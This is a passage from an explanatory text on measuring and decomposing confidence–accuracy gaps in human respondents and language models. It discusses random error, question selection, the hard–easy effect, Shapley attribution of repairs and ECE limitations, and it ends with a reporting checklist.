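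When a question is repeated, people may remember their earlier number, so it helps to put many other questions in between. With randomness turned off, a language model will usually repeat its answer exactly, so the evaluator has to change something irrelevant, such as the order of the answer options. Repetition also can't detect a constant error, such as writing 90% every time one believes 80%, because the answers don't vary.

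Juslin and colleagues estimated error from the shape of the calibration curve by fitting a model with perfectly calibrated beliefs and random response error to almost 40,000 responses from their laboratory. The model matched the data closely with an error variance of 0.02, a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. However, Merkle points out in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that this kind of error term can produce the same effects as several systematic biases, so the estimate probably includes some bias. Merkle adds that Olsson, Juslin and Winman also discuss the estimate's surprisingly large size in *The role of random error in confidence judgment* (2008). An evaluator who estimates error from the same curve they are trying to explain will tend to attribute too much of its shape to error.

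In 2021, Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed a model that divides forecasters' errors into bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to rate events as too likely or too unlikely. Information is how closely forecasts follow what later happens, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. They applied the model to forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence community and found that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together had each improved accuracy partly by reducing noise. But noise in this model can come from either the forecaster's belief or the reported number, so measuring response error still requires repeated reports. Bias in this model also differs from overconfidence, since a forecaster can be overconfident in both directions without rating events as too likely on average.

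### Trick questions and random samples

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argue that general-knowledge tests contain too many questions that people's usual clues lead them to answer wrongly. For example, almost everyone asked whether New York or Rome is farther north wrongly picks New York. A test writer is much less likely to ask whether Berlin is farther north than Rome, where the usual clues lead to the right answer.

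In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on a clue, and their confidence matches how often that clue works in everyday life. To judge which of two West German cities was larger, for example, someone could pick the one with a team in the top soccer league if the other had none. The city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. A person who used this clue and gave 91% confidence would be well calibrated across all such pairs. But if a test writer picked 50 of these pairs, including 20 exceptions, the same person would be right only 60% of the time.

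To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz both kinds of question. They took 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They also drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs.

| Questions | Mean confidence | Share right | Confidence gap | Share right at 100% confidence |
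|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 | 72.4% |
| Random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 | 90.8% |

The students were not overconfident on average for the city pairs, but their calibration curve was still too flat. They were underconfident at the low end of the scale and overconfident at the high end, as in the two-level example. A second experiment with 97 students and new cities gave gaps of 2 to 4 points for the random pairs and 14 to 16 for general knowledge.

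But the random pairs were also much easier. In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that difficulty alone could explain the result. Gigerenzer and colleagues had already selected 50 city pairs that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, and found that the students were overconfident on those too. They concluded that selection mattered rather than topic. But this finding fits Griffin and Tversky's explanation equally well, because choosing questions that people got wrong makes a test both harder and less representative.

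Juslin and colleagues could separate the two explanations better because they had results from 130 groups of participants who had answered two-option general-knowledge questions. Only 35 of the groups had received questions about items drawn at random from a defined set, such as all the countries of the world.

| Question sets | Groups | Mean confidence | Share right | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
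| Selected | 95 | 73% | 64% | +9 |
| Random | 35 | 73% | 72% | +1 |
| Selected, matched for difficulty | 29 | 75% | 65% | +10 |
| Random, matched for difficulty | 12 | 70% | 65% | +5 |

At the same level of difficulty, random sampling halved the gap between confidence and accuracy, so question selection has an effect separate from difficulty. The remaining five points on hard random sets could be bias, but Juslin and colleagues' error model predicts a gap of two or three points at this accuracy from scale-end effects alone. The average gap also has a margin of error of two points, so little of it is left for bias to explain.

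In an earlier review, *Confidence in judgment*, Harvey (1997) concluded that some overconfidence remains even with representative questions. Harvey also objected that researchers who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to mean something different by the term than the psychologists who first tried to explain it. The two-level example shows one way the meanings can differ. The respondent looks overconfident at 90%, but overall their confidence is no higher than their accuracy.

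### Why almost everyone shows a hard–easy effect

Griffin and Tversky's objection relied on the hard–easy effect, in which people tend to be more overconfident on hard tests than on easy ones. In Juslin and colleagues' review, overconfidence fell by about 7 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy on selected questions, and by about 5 points on randomly chosen ones. Psychologists have proposed many explanations for the effect, including that people fail to notice how hard a test is.

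Part of the effect comes from using the same accuracy figure twice, once to measure difficulty and once to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose someone has 75% confidence and a 75% chance of being right on every question. By luck, they get 80% on one test and 70% on another. The first test looks easy and shows five points of underconfidence, while the second looks hard and shows five points of overconfidence. An evaluator can avoid this by splitting each test at random, using one half to measure difficulty and the other to measure the gap.

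Juslin and colleagues corrected for this problem and for scale-end effects in the data from their own random samples. Before the corrections, the gap fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. Afterward, it fell by 2.0 points, with a margin of error of 2.7, so they could no longer be sure of any effect.

Merkle went further in 2009 and proved that almost all respondents should show a hard–easy effect. If d is the share of answers right on each test and f is the mean confidence, the confidence gap is f − d, and

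cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

A negative result means the gap shrinks as accuracy rises, which is the hard–easy effect. This must happen if confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Accuracy usually varies more, because each answer is scored as either 0 or 1, while confidence ratings lie in between.

Merkle shows that the effect appears in a respondent with calibrated beliefs and random error whenever the variance of the error is less than the average of t(1 − t), where t is the chance of being right on each question. That average is between about 0.09 and 0.21 on the tests Merkle considers, while estimates of people's error variance range from 0.015 to 0.03. The effect disappears only if respondents are nearly certain about every question. Because it appears both in perfectly calibrated respondents and in students who rush through a test writing down arbitrary numbers,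 it can't be used to tell how good someone's judgment is.

The size of the hard–easy effect can still be informative. In Merkle's calculations, the tests differ in difficulty only because each contains a limited number of questions from the same pool, so the effect comes from chance and shrinks on longer tests. For someone with a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, accuracy typically varies by about 9 points on a 25-question test but only 1.4 points on a 1,000-question test. A 20-point gap on the longer test would need another explanation. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* says that the hard–easy effect can be explained as a mere statistical artifact of random errors, but Merkle's proof supports this only for the effect's direction.

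### When rational people should look miscalibrated

Imperfect information can produce a hard–easy effect in beliefs as well as in reports. In Moore and Healy's experiment, students overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones. Suppose a student usually gets 7 out of 10 but has a vague feeling that they got only 3 this time. If past results and the feeling are equally reliable, a sensible estimate is 5. If the true score is 3, the student has overestimated it by two points despite using the available evidence well.

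Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, shows that people can look miscalibrated even when their confidence is exactly what their evidence supports. Suppose an urn contains 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed ones, and someone draws a coin and tosses it 100 times. Before the draw, a rational person is 60% confident that any given toss will land heads. But the hit rate will be either 100% or 0%, so that person is certain to look badly miscalibrated.

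The same thing can happen on a knowledge test if many answers depend on one fact. Someone who misremembers when a war began may get ten dates wrong, but those ten mistakes are only slightly stronger evidence of overconfidence than one mistake would be.

Dorst also describes how an evaluator can make any rational person look overconfident by taking a test on which they are well calibrated and removing the true claims. They will still be 80% confident in many of the remaining claims, all of which are false. Rational people expect their own beliefs to be calibrated, but they don't know how the evaluator chose the questions.

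Humanity's Last Exam similarly kept only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose an older model gets 80% of a large pool of questions right, and an exam includes only the 20% it gets wrong. A newer model gets 40% of those right and 90% of the rest, so its accuracy on the whole pool is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%. If it states 80% confidence on every question because it can't tell the two groups apart, it is perfectly calibrated on average over the pool but overconfident by 40 points on the exam. Selection could therefore account for much of the miscalibration that remains on Humanity's Last Exam after correcting the answer key.

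A gap of this kind is still genuine miscalibration on the questions in the test, but it may not exist on other questions. Dorst recommends predicting how a rational person would do on the test and comparing real people with that prediction. This is difficult for most tests, because it requires knowing what evidence people have. A more practical option is to define the set of questions that matters, such as those customers put to a model in one month, and sample from it at random. If customers mostly ask about things they find hard to check, a hard test may be appropriate, and overconfidence on it is a real problem for them whatever its cause.

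### Evidence that error isn't the whole explanation

If random error and question selection were the only causes of overconfidence, changing how people think about the options shouldn't affect it much. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, tested this with two-option questions, such as whether Shakespeare was born in Stratford-on-Avon or London. They propose that people first notice which option feels more familiar, then search their memory for reasons it is correct, and hardly consider the other one. People usually find their own explanations convincing, so they become too confident.

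In the usual procedure, people choose an answer and rate their confidence in it from 50% to 100%. In the alternative, they choose an answer and then see the question again with only one of the options. They imagine that this is the only option they have seen and rate the chance that it is true from 0% to 100%, then do the same for the other option. If someone gives Stratford 80% and London 40%, one way to combine the ratings is to divide 80 by their total of 120, which gives a confidence of 67% in Stratford.

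Rating the options separately reduced both confidence and overconfidence in two experiments. Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory predicts no such reduction, because it holds that a single clue determines both the answer and the confidence. A fixed amount of random error in reported confidence wouldn't produce the reduction either.

Random error could still have contributed if the alternative procedure changed the amount of error. Combining two ratings may cancel some of it, and on a hard test with a scale that starts at 50%, less error would mean lower average confidence. Having each person repeat the separate ratings of the options would show whether their combined ratings were more stable. An earlier study reduced overconfidence by having people write reasons for and against each option, but later researchers had difficulty replicating the result.

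People's beliefs about their own ability may also systematically affect their confidence. *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence* (Van Marcke et al., 2024) reports that changing people's prior beliefs could make them either underconfident or overconfident. Random error alone would not shift confidence in a consistent direction when those beliefs change. These experiments show that systematic causes exist, but they don't show how much of the overconfidence on an ordinary test comes from them.

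### The hard–easy effect in language models

Michael and colleagues found a strong hard–easy effect in their 11 models, which date from 2024 and 2025. They attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, though they add that models may also lack relevant knowledge without being aware of it. On Merkle's argument, the direction of the effect is no surprise, so the question is whether error could make it as large as it was. GPT-4o's results on three of the tests were:

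| Test | Questions | Mean confidence | Share right | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions from a law-school entrance exam | 86 | 85.6% | 36.0% | +49.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 173 | 79.4% | 93.1% | −13.7 |
| Science trivia | 995 | 92.0% | 96.9% | −4.9 |

Suppose the model's reports contained as much random error as Juslin and colleagues estimated for people, a standard deviation of 14 points. A belief of 97% would then produce an average report of about 93%, because reports can't go above 100%. That is enough to explain most of the underconfidence on science trivia. On reading comprehension, the same error would turn a belief of 93% into an average report of 90%, which explains only about 3 of the 14 points of underconfidence.

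On the logic questions, random error can also raise confidence because the models rated all five options and the researchers counted the highest-rated one as the answer. This favors options whose ratings are too high by chance. If a model could not tell the options apart and rated each at 20%, with 14 points of random error, the highest rating would average about 36%. The model would look overconfident by 16 points, about a third of GPT-4o's actual gap. Chance in question selection adds an uncertainty of only about five points, so most of the gap must have another cause.

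The life-expectancy test is better suited to this question because its true probabilities come from life tables, so luck didn't affect the measured accuracy. When a guess had to be within one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Random error as large as that in human reports, cut off at zero, would raise the average report from 9.6% to only about 12%.

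Larger random errors don't fit the results well either. Between the hardest and easiest versions, the true probability rose by 82 points, to 92.0%, but mean confidence rose by only 46 points, to 80.5%. The models would produce these averages if 56% of their reports were correct and 44% were numbers unrelated to the question, averaging 66%. But the true probability averaged only about 53% over the whole test, so the unrelated numbers would still be too high on average. The results therefore suggest that the models both respond weakly to difficulty and tend to report high numbers.

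The effect also varied greatly between models. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose for each point of added difficulty. A value of 0 means confidence falls by as much as difficulty rises, and 1 means confidence doesn't change at all.

| Model | Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | Mean confidence | Mean true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 1.00 | 79.8% | 53.0% |
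| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 59.8% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.18 | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.05 | 57.2% | 54.4% |

Claude Haiku 3 gave about the same high confidence no matter how close its guess had to be. The models received almost the same questions, so question selection can't explain the differences between them. Some models may have remembered the life tables. When the researchers had another model read the responses, it found strong evidence of this in about 71% of DeepSeek-R1's but almost none in Claude Sonnet 3.7's, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 also adjusted its confidence well.

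Question selection matters more on another of the tests, where models rated answers that the researchers supplied and presented as the model's own. About half of these came from a collection of deliberately false answers, so only 52.1% were true. Claude Sonnet 4's mean confidence was 95.7%, about 44 points too high. If all the answers had been true, it would have looked well calibrated or slightly underconfident. But selection doesn't explain its high ratings of the false answers. Even if it gave every true answer 100%, its confidence in the false ones must have averaged about 91%. GPT-o3 rated the same answers and was almost perfectly calibrated, with a mean confidence of 53.8%.

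Michael and colleagues collected only one response to each question, and ran all the models except GPT-o3 on a setting that removes most randomness, so their data can't directly show how much random error the reports contain. The life-expectancy test can be used to estimate it without repeating any question. A 40-year-old man and a 41-year-old man have almost the same chance of dying within five years of a given age, so a model's confidence should barely change between them. If it goes from 35% at 40 to 50% at 41 and back to 35% at 42, the size of those jumps gives an estimate of the error.

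## Working out how much each cause contributes

Each check gives an estimate for one cause of the confidence gap, but the estimates may not add up to the whole, because a single answer can have two things wrong with it. In the running example, repairing the answer key raised the number of right answers from 72 to 80. Suppose the evaluator also rewords the unclear questions, asks the respondent again, and marks both sets of answers with both keys. Mean confidence stays the same:

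| Repairs | Mean confidence | Marked right | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 72 | +13 |
| Answer key only | 85% | 80 | +5 |
| Question wording only | 85% | 75 | +10 |
| Both | 85% | 82 | +3 |

Repairing the answer key removes eight points by itself and rewording the questions removes three, but together they remove ten instead of eleven because both fix the same question. It asks which country has the most time zones. The key lists Russia, and the respondent answered France, which has more if its overseas territories count. Repairing the key to accept France makes the answer right. Rewording the question to exclude overseas territories also makes it right, because the respondent then answers Russia.

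Earlier, marking the answers to the three misread questions according to how the respondent understood them reduced the gap to two points. Rewording the questions leaves the gap at three points because the respondent got one of them wrong even when it was clear.

### Averaging over the order of repair

An evaluator who repairs the key first will credit it with eight points and the wording with two. One who starts with the wording will credit it with three points and the key with seven. Banks have the same problem when they explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's. As Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe, analysts often update one input at a time and credit it with the resulting change, so the credit depends on the order. One remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's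 contribution over all possible orders:

key = (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5 points

wording = (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 points

These add up to the ten points that the repairs removed. The remaining three points may include misuse of the scale, random error or the effect of how the questions were chosen, so they are not necessarily genuine miscalibration.

Three repairs can be made in six orders, which together involve eight versions of the test. A repair's share is one third of its effect when it comes first, plus one third of its effect when it comes last, plus one sixth of its effect after each of the other two alone. In general, k repairs need 2ᵏ versions, so five need 32. But the evaluator can apply new keys and graders to old answers, so if two of the five repairs concern scoring, only eight sets of answers are needed, each marked in four ways.

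The results can depend heavily on the choice of method. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (Naszodi, 2021) used census data from five countries to estimate changes in the social gap between people with different levels of education. For some countries and periods, an order-dependent method and an order-independent one gave very different results.

Averaging makes the shares add up, but it doesn't show which fault is more basic. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models with 12 versions of the instructions. When they scored Gemma 2 on a multiple-choice science test by which option it gave the highest probability, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions. Accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of only half a point, when they had another model mark its written answers instead.

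That study did not measure confidence, but if the model had always stated 95%, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would have been 70 points with the worst instructions and the original scoring. Improving the instructions, the scoring or both would have reduced the gap to about five points. Whichever was fixed first would get credit for all 65 points, and averaging over the two possible orders would give each 32.5. Yet the instructions hardly mattered once the scoring was sound, so the scoring was the more basic fault. An evaluator should therefore report the gap for every version of the test, along with the share assigned to each cause.

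A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. When people marked 50 of Gemma's answers under all 12 versions, 86% of the questions had the same mark throughout. On a harder, graduate-level science test, only 52% did.

Some combinations of repairs make no sense. If the evaluator rewords the desert question to ask about hot deserts, the old answer, Antarctica, is wrong. Mei and Lin recommend treating such dependent changes as a single input. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the old answer correct by asking for the largest desert, including polar ones.

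If a combination of repairs hasn't been tested, the evaluator can still put limits on each cause's share. Suppose the missing version is the one with only the wording repaired. If neither repair ever raises the gap, the gap in that version must be between 3 and 13 points. The key's share is then between (8 + 0)/2 = 4 and (8 + 10)/2 = 9 points, and the wording's is between 1 and 6. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) applies the same idea to an economic model of exports. The limits for lower tariffs and lower firing costs overlapped, so it was unclear from the calculation which had contributed more.

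### Why ECE can't be divided this way

A repair that turns one wrong answer into a right one always lowers the confidence gap by the same amount. The same repair can raise or lower ECE, because ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy.

Suppose a respondent gives 80% confidence to all 100 answers and the grader marks 70 right. Repairing the key adds ten right answers, and repairing the wording adds ten different ones:

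| Repairs | Marked right | Confidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | +10 | 10 |
| Answer key only | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Question wording only | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 90 | −10 | 10 |

Correcting the scoring and correcting the wording each lower the confidence gap by ten points, whichever is done first. Each correction lowers ECE by ten points if it comes first and raises it by ten if it comes second, so its average contribution across the two orders is zero. The two faults together had made an underconfident respondent look overconfident, but ECE is the same before either correction as it is after both.

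*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a similar result for small classifiers trained on labels written by a language model. With 10% of the training labels deliberately made wrong, the confidence gap went from +6.6 points to −4.6, while ECE only fell from 7.0 to 6.4. Splitting ECE into an overconfident and an underconfident part, as *V-ECE* does, shows the shift from overconfidence to underconfidence. The two parts add up to ECE, and the overconfident part minus the underconfident part equals the confidence gap, so the overconfident part is half the sum of ECE and the gap. It fell from 6.8 points to 0.9, while the underconfident part rose from 0.2 to 5.5. The result with 10% wrong labels comes from a single training run, but runs with more wrong labels were also underconfident.

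*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives a test for errors that cancel out in the confidence gap. If the signed error is smaller in absolute value than ECE, the respondent is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. An evaluator can then divide the signed gap among the causes separately at each level.

Small samples also inflate ECE. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) gives an example in which the true error is one point but the average measured error is 2.5 points, because estimates from different samples fall on both sides of zero and taking absolute values makes the negative ones positive. In simulations of perfectly calibrated models, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) found that 5% of 681-item samples had an ECE above about 5 points,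 and 5% of 25-item samples had an ECE above 20 points. An ECE calculated only from a few dozen repaired questions is therefore nearly useless.

To see the key's effect at each level of confidence without regrading every answer, an evaluator can use the error rates from a scoring audit. If the grader rejects a share f of right answers and accepts a share g of wrong ones, then

true hit rate = (measured hit rate − g)/(1 − f − g)

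In the running example, f is 10% and g is zero, so the correction changes the measured hit rates from 52%, 64% and 86% to 58%, 71% and 96%. Full regrading gave 56%, 72% and 96%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses a similar correction to estimate ECE from several unreliable graders. The correction works only if the grader's error rates are the same at every confidence level, and errors in the estimates of f and g carry over to the result.

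### Sampling error and paired comparisons

With 72 of 100 answers right, the standard error of accuracy is √(0.72 × 0.28/100), or 4.5 points, so the 95% margin is about ±9 points. The margin for the confidence gap is slightly smaller because right answers tended to have higher confidence. If we take each answer's confidence minus its correctness, the variance of these differences is the Brier score minus the squared gap, here 0.198 − 0.13² = 0.181, which gives a margin of ±8.3 points. On other questions of the same kind, the 13-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 21 points.

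Comparing two separate samples is even less precise. If the evaluator used the old key on 100 questions and the repaired key on 100 others, the eight-point difference would have a margin of about 12 points. But if the evaluator marks the same 100 answers with both keys, 92 marks stay the same and eight go from wrong to right. The variance of the change is then 0.08 × 0.92 per question, and the margin falls to 5.3 points. Separate samples would need almost 500 questions each to get the same margin.

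The general formula for two sets of marks, A and B, is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is large when both sets tend to have correct answers to the same questions. For this reason, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons for nearly all tests of language models. Pairing usually helps less when comparing two models, since they fail on different questions. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), pairing reduces the variance by a third.

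The margin of 5.3 points applies to the key's effect on other questions. On these 100, the key lowered the respondent's score by exactly eight marks. The effect of rewording is uncertain even on these 100, because asking again produces new answers, and some would have changed even without the rewording. If three answers go from wrong to right and none go the other way, the estimate is three points. But if rewording had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, three changes would still all go the same way a quarter of the time. If five answers improve and two get worse, the estimate is still three points, with a margin of about five. An evaluator would need over 1,000 questions to measure an effect of this size to within a point.

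A language model can answer both wordings of a question in separate conversations. People need to be split into a group for each wording, but the evaluator can still pair the results by question. Answers from the same person, or to questions about the same passage, provide less information than the same number of independent answers. Fifty people answering 100 questions each, for example, don't provide 5,000 independent answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustering such related answers when calculating the standard error.

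Finally, the evaluator needs to know how much harmless rewording changes the confidence ratings. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet in two equivalent ways how confident they were on 100 questions, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. The wording of the confidence request seems to matter more than the wording of the instructions for answering. Xia and colleagues used a robustness score where 1 means no change, and found an average of 0.913 when they varied the request and 0.986 when they varied the instructions, though some of their requests also used a different scale.

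### Excluding people who fail a comprehension check

Evaluators often drop respondents who fail a comprehension question and treat the remaining gap as the result for people who understood. A dispute about how people value lotteries shows how this can mislead. In 2024, the economist Ryan Oprea asked participants to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors", such as 10% of $25 for certain. They made similar errors on both, which suggested that errors usually attributed to feelings about risk come partly from the difficulty of working out the value.

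In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalyzed the original study's data and found that 75% of participants had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median value of the mirrors was correct and only the lotteries showed the usual errors. They concluded that confusion had produced the original result.

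Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected that this depended on using the median. On average, the same 25% of participants still misvalued the mirrors in the original direction. Oprea also argued that the comprehension questions mostly measured effort. Participants could keep guessing until they were right, and errors on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first relevant question to the last. Participants who made more mistakes on the questions also made larger errors in valuing both mirrors and lotteries, but mistaking mirrors for lotteries should have affected only the mirror valuations.

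But passing the comprehension questions didn't guarantee understanding either. In Simonsohn's reanalysis on the research blog Data Colada, 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing 10% of $25 above 90% of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% gave incoherent answers. The questions seem to have excluded many people who went on to understand the task and kept some who didn't.

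In most experiments, exclusion makes less difference. In *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding*, Lundmark (2025) compared results with and without people who had failed attention checks. Among those who passed, effects were significantly stronger in 23 comparisons, significantly weaker in two, and not significantly different in 41. Excluding those who failed removed 77,119 respondents, 40% of the data, without changing any experiment's main conclusion. However, these experiments compared randomly assigned groups, whereas the confidence gap is a simple average, so it is more sensitive to who remains in the sample.

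People who fail a check may differ in ways that affect their calibration. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* reports that 33 people excluded for failing attention checks differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on conscientiousness and impulsivity, from the 919 who were kept. If people who fail also know less, excluding them raises accuracy and narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, even if nobody misread anything.

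Suppose 60% of respondents pass a check and have a gap of 7 points, while the 40% who fail have a gap of 22. Excluding those who fail lowers the overall gap from 13 points to 7, which appears to show that misunderstanding caused 6 points of it. The evaluator then gives everyone a second test, equally hard but with wording that nobody misreads. Those who passed the check have a gap of 6 points on this test, and those who failed have a gap of 18. The difference between the groups has fallen from 15 points to 12, so misunderstanding accounts for 3 points of the original difference. Its effect on the overall gap is 0.40 × 3, or 1.2 points instead of 6.

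Another remedy is to keep every respondent and adjust for traits that affect both attention and the outcome, as *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* recommends. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* suggests measuring attention before the experiment, with questions about an unrelated passage, and then analyzing the results by attention score. A better option is to randomly give half of the respondents a fuller explanation of the task and compare the two complete groups. This keeps the weaker respondents in the sample and helps them understand the task.

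Evaluators should check understanding of the question and of the confidence scale separately. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), one task showed a grid in which every square was black, meaning no project had succeeded. Of 118 participants, 115 reported this correctly. Fourteen participants did not report being 100% confident, but all 14 had reported the grid correctly, so a check on the grid alone would have passed them.

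### Correcting a reading or changing a belief

Even a well-measured effect of rewording has two possible explanations. A plainer question may remove a misreading, or it may make people think harder and form a better belief, in which case their original overconfidence was genuine. The same doubt applies to the 65% reduction in interval overconfidence and to the benefit of judging two options separately.

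One way to separate the two is to ask some people to reconsider without changing the wording. Here are invented confidence gaps for four random groups:

| | Original wording | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Answer once | +20 | +12 |
| Answer, then reconsider | +14 | +11 |

The plainer wording reduces apparent miscalibration by eight points among people who answer once, but by only three among people who reconsider. At least three points can therefore be removed only by changing the wording, while the other five can be removed by either rewording or reconsidering. The cause of those five is unclear, because people who reconsider may reread the question and notice that they had misread it.

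Asking people how they understood the original question can help show why a plainer version changes their answers. Suppose 15 of 100 people misread the original, and 18 switch to the right answer when they see the plainer version. If 14 of those 18 had misread the original, the new wording mostly worked by correcting their reading. If only three had, the people who misread it switched about as often as everyone else, and the new wording probably worked by making people think again.

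Thinking again may have little effect on calibration in some tasks. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, people gave estimates with 90% intervals and then did so again, in some groups after considering why they might be wrong. The intervals contained the true value 30% to 34% of the time on the first attempt and 31% to 35% on the second. So thinking again probably doesn't explain the 18-point improvement that Soll and Klayman got by asking for each end of an interval separately.

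The comparison is useful only if the instruction to reconsider works. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* found that having people justify their decisions and giving them a long training session on common errors both improved reasoning. Another method, meant to put people in a reasoning frame of mind, led them to report more reflection but did not detectably improve their performance. Evaluators should therefore test the instruction on separate problems instead of asking people whether they thought harder.

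Comprehension checks can also change how people think. *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan* cites a finding by Hauser and Schwarz that people did better on tricky problems after answering an attention check. If only the group with the new wording gets such a check, the evaluator can't tell whether the wording or the check reduced the gap.

Rewording some of the clear questions also helps here. If rewording corrects a misreading, results should improve only on the unclear questions. If it prompts more careful thinking, results should improve on both kinds, provided they are equally difficult.

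A change in a language model's confidence rating can be hard to interpret even when its answer stays the same. Kim and Kang found that giving models their own answers again changed mean confidence by at most 2.2 points on any test. But when the researchers supplied correct trivia answers, the models gave the usual form of a name 11 points more confidence than an accepted alternative. Nothing new indicated that the answer was right, so a change of this size doesn't prove that a misreading or a belief has been corrected.

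### What a report should disclose

No published study appears to have fixed the answer key, the question wording and the response format both separately and together on the same items. Kim and Kang come closest. They varied the marking rule, the response format and the instructions given before an answer, but they did not vary the questions, and most of their comparisons changed one thing at a time.

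Their results show the order problem. Requiring an exact match with the key lowered accuracy by about 11 points. When they measured token probabilities after a bare question, this changed the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probabilities by an average of 18 points. When they used the prompt that had produced the answer, the difference changed by only half a point. After a bare question, stated confidence was usually above accuracy and the token probabilities below it, so lower accuracy made stated confidence look worse calibrated and the token probabilities look better. With the original prompt, both were above accuracy, so both looked worse by about the same amount.

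Kim and Kang end with a list of what to report when comparing confidence measures. A report that divides a gap among its causes needs a somewhat longer one:

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Questions | The population they represent, how the evaluator chose them, and the original and repaired wording |
| Answers | The full prompt, the model version and settings, and whether the rated answer was the respondent's own |
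| Confidence request | Its exact wording, scale, timing and payment rule, and what counts as being right |
| Scoring | Both versions of the key, the marking rule, the estimates of f and g with their counts, and the number of disputed items |
| Missing data | The number of unreadable or missing ratings, and the gap with and without any excluded respondents |
| Measures | Mean confidence, accuracy and the signed gap, along with ECE and its bins, and AUROC |
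| Division of the gap | The gap for every combination of repairs, the shares under each order and their average, and the amount left over |
| Uncertainty | Margins for the gap and for each repair, whether the comparisons were paired, and how the analysis handled related answers |
| Interpretation | The results of any reconsideration group or follow-up question, and which repairs may have changed beliefs |
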